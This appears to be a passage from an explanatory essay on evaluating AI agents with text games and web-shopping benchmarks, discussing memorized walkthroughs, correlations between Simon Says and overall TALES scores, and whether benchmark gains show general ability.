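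A model may also do well on a famous game because it remembers the solution. On the first move of *Zork*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary includes the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think the newest models differ from earlier ones mainly in being better at returning to a remembered solution after something goes wrong. One success they describe is harder to attribute to memory. In *Break-In*, a less documented game, the model worked out that wearing a red hat might make a cockerel mistake it for another rooster, and the cockerel let it into the chicken coop.

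ALFWorld can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Nine configurations have perfect scores on it, but their Jericho scores range from 13.0% to 22.8%. Models without perfect ALFWorld scores can rank differently on the two benchmarks. For example, Grok 4.3 solved 96.7% of ALFWorld games and o1 only 28.3%, but o1 did slightly better on Jericho.

### Why repeating commands predicts the whole score

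In the basic version of Simon Says, one of the TextWorldExpress games, the agent repeats the command it is given each turn. In another version, the agent gets the whole list of commands at the start and has to remember it. Cui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between a model's average score on these games and its overall TALES score.

The correlation of 0.79 is strong, and a straight line through the results accounts for about 62% (0.79²) of the variation between models. The games overlap only slightly with the total, because nine of the 122 TALES tasks are versions of Simon Says.

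Some of the connection is probably direct, because an agent that can't copy a command or keep its place in a list will struggle in any long text game. Cui and colleagues use Simon Says as a quick check of whether a model is ready for the harder games.

The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. Overall scores run from 0.7 to 64.2, and the weakest models fail at nearly everything. Larger and newer models tend to be better at both repeating commands and planning, so the two abilities can correlate even if neither contributes to the other. The correlation would probably be weaker among the top ten models, whose overall scores differ by only six points.

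High correlations between tests are normal for language models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which the average correlation between twelve tests was 0.73 across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the average correlation was lower, at 0.56.

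A correlation between scores on ALFWorld and scores on some realistic task would not show that ALFWorld measures planning, since Simon Says scores might correlate with that task just as well. It would be more useful to test whether ALFWorld predicts performance on the task better than Simon Says or a mathematics test does.

General ability doesn't always predict agent performance. *APTBench* (2025) compared models' scores on general tests of knowledge, code and mathematics with their scores on agent tests of software repair, command-line work and customer service, and found weak, mostly negative correlations. This could be due to the choice of models, because specialized training matters more among models of similar overall strength.

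Results for individual tasks would show more closely how ALFWorld and WebShop scores are related. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentBoard* page covers 867 tasks from nine environments, including these two, but ranks its 13 models only by their overall averages. The models are also old, with GPT-4 in first place at 40.7%. Thirteen models are too few for a precise estimate. If their ALFWorld and WebShop scores had a correlation of 0.79, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.93.

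### What a working website adds

AgentBoard's examples show how much web tasks can differ. A typical WebShop task asks for water-resistant brown pants for less than 40 dollars. Other tasks ask the agent to preview a new theme for an online shop, post a notice in a forum about books, or find a university on a map by its number of Turing Award winners. For these, the agent has to find the right controls, fill in forms or combine facts from different places, which takes more than matching a product to a description. Of the 13 models, one solved the pants task and none solved any of the other three.

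Live shops are harder still because pages change, products sell out, pop-ups cover buttons, and an order may require a login, an address and a payment. WebShop's trial on Amazon and eBay avoided most of these problems, so even a high score in that trial would be little evidence that an agent could complete an order safely.

*PACE* (2026) notes that realistic tests often need browsers or special software and can be sensitive to the harness and to outside services. An agent's score may drop because a website changed, so small differences between training methods are hard to measure.

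### The case for small environments

Wang and colleagues call games such as Sokoban and Minesweeper an "ideal testbed" because they have clear rules and verifiable results, and because solvers can judge every move. CAST depends on such solvers, but no program can calculate how many more clicks an agent needs to satisfy a customer. Cui and colleagues add that text games let a model act in ordinary language, so a failure is less likely to come from an unfamiliar programming interface.

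How an agent behaves in simple games may also predict how it behaves in harder ones. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps instead of 100 on Jericho. The models that gained most tended to be those that had kept reaching new situations late in the other, mostly synthetic games (rank correlation 0.93). Models that repeated failed commands in those games tended to gain least (−0.82). With only seven models and several measures tried, the exact figures may not hold up. Still, the finding suggests that how an agent plays may generalize better than whether it wins. *PACE* similarly proposes that a careful selection of simpler questions could predict success on expensive agent benchmarks.

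One objection is that researchers often use benchmark results to claim more than that one method outperforms another. Xi and colleagues point out that most studies train and test agents in the same environment, while real users bring unfamiliar tasks and tools. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which agents that score well on popular benchmarks do much worse at office work. Their own results show that a method can score better in the training environment because it has made the agent more narrowly specialized.

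Success rates in one environment are enough to compare training methods there, but to claim that training produced a better general agent, researchers would also need to test the model before and after training in environments it has not practised. This would add little work, because small text environments don't take much compute to run. Xi and colleagues used between 90 and 400 test tasks for each of their environments.
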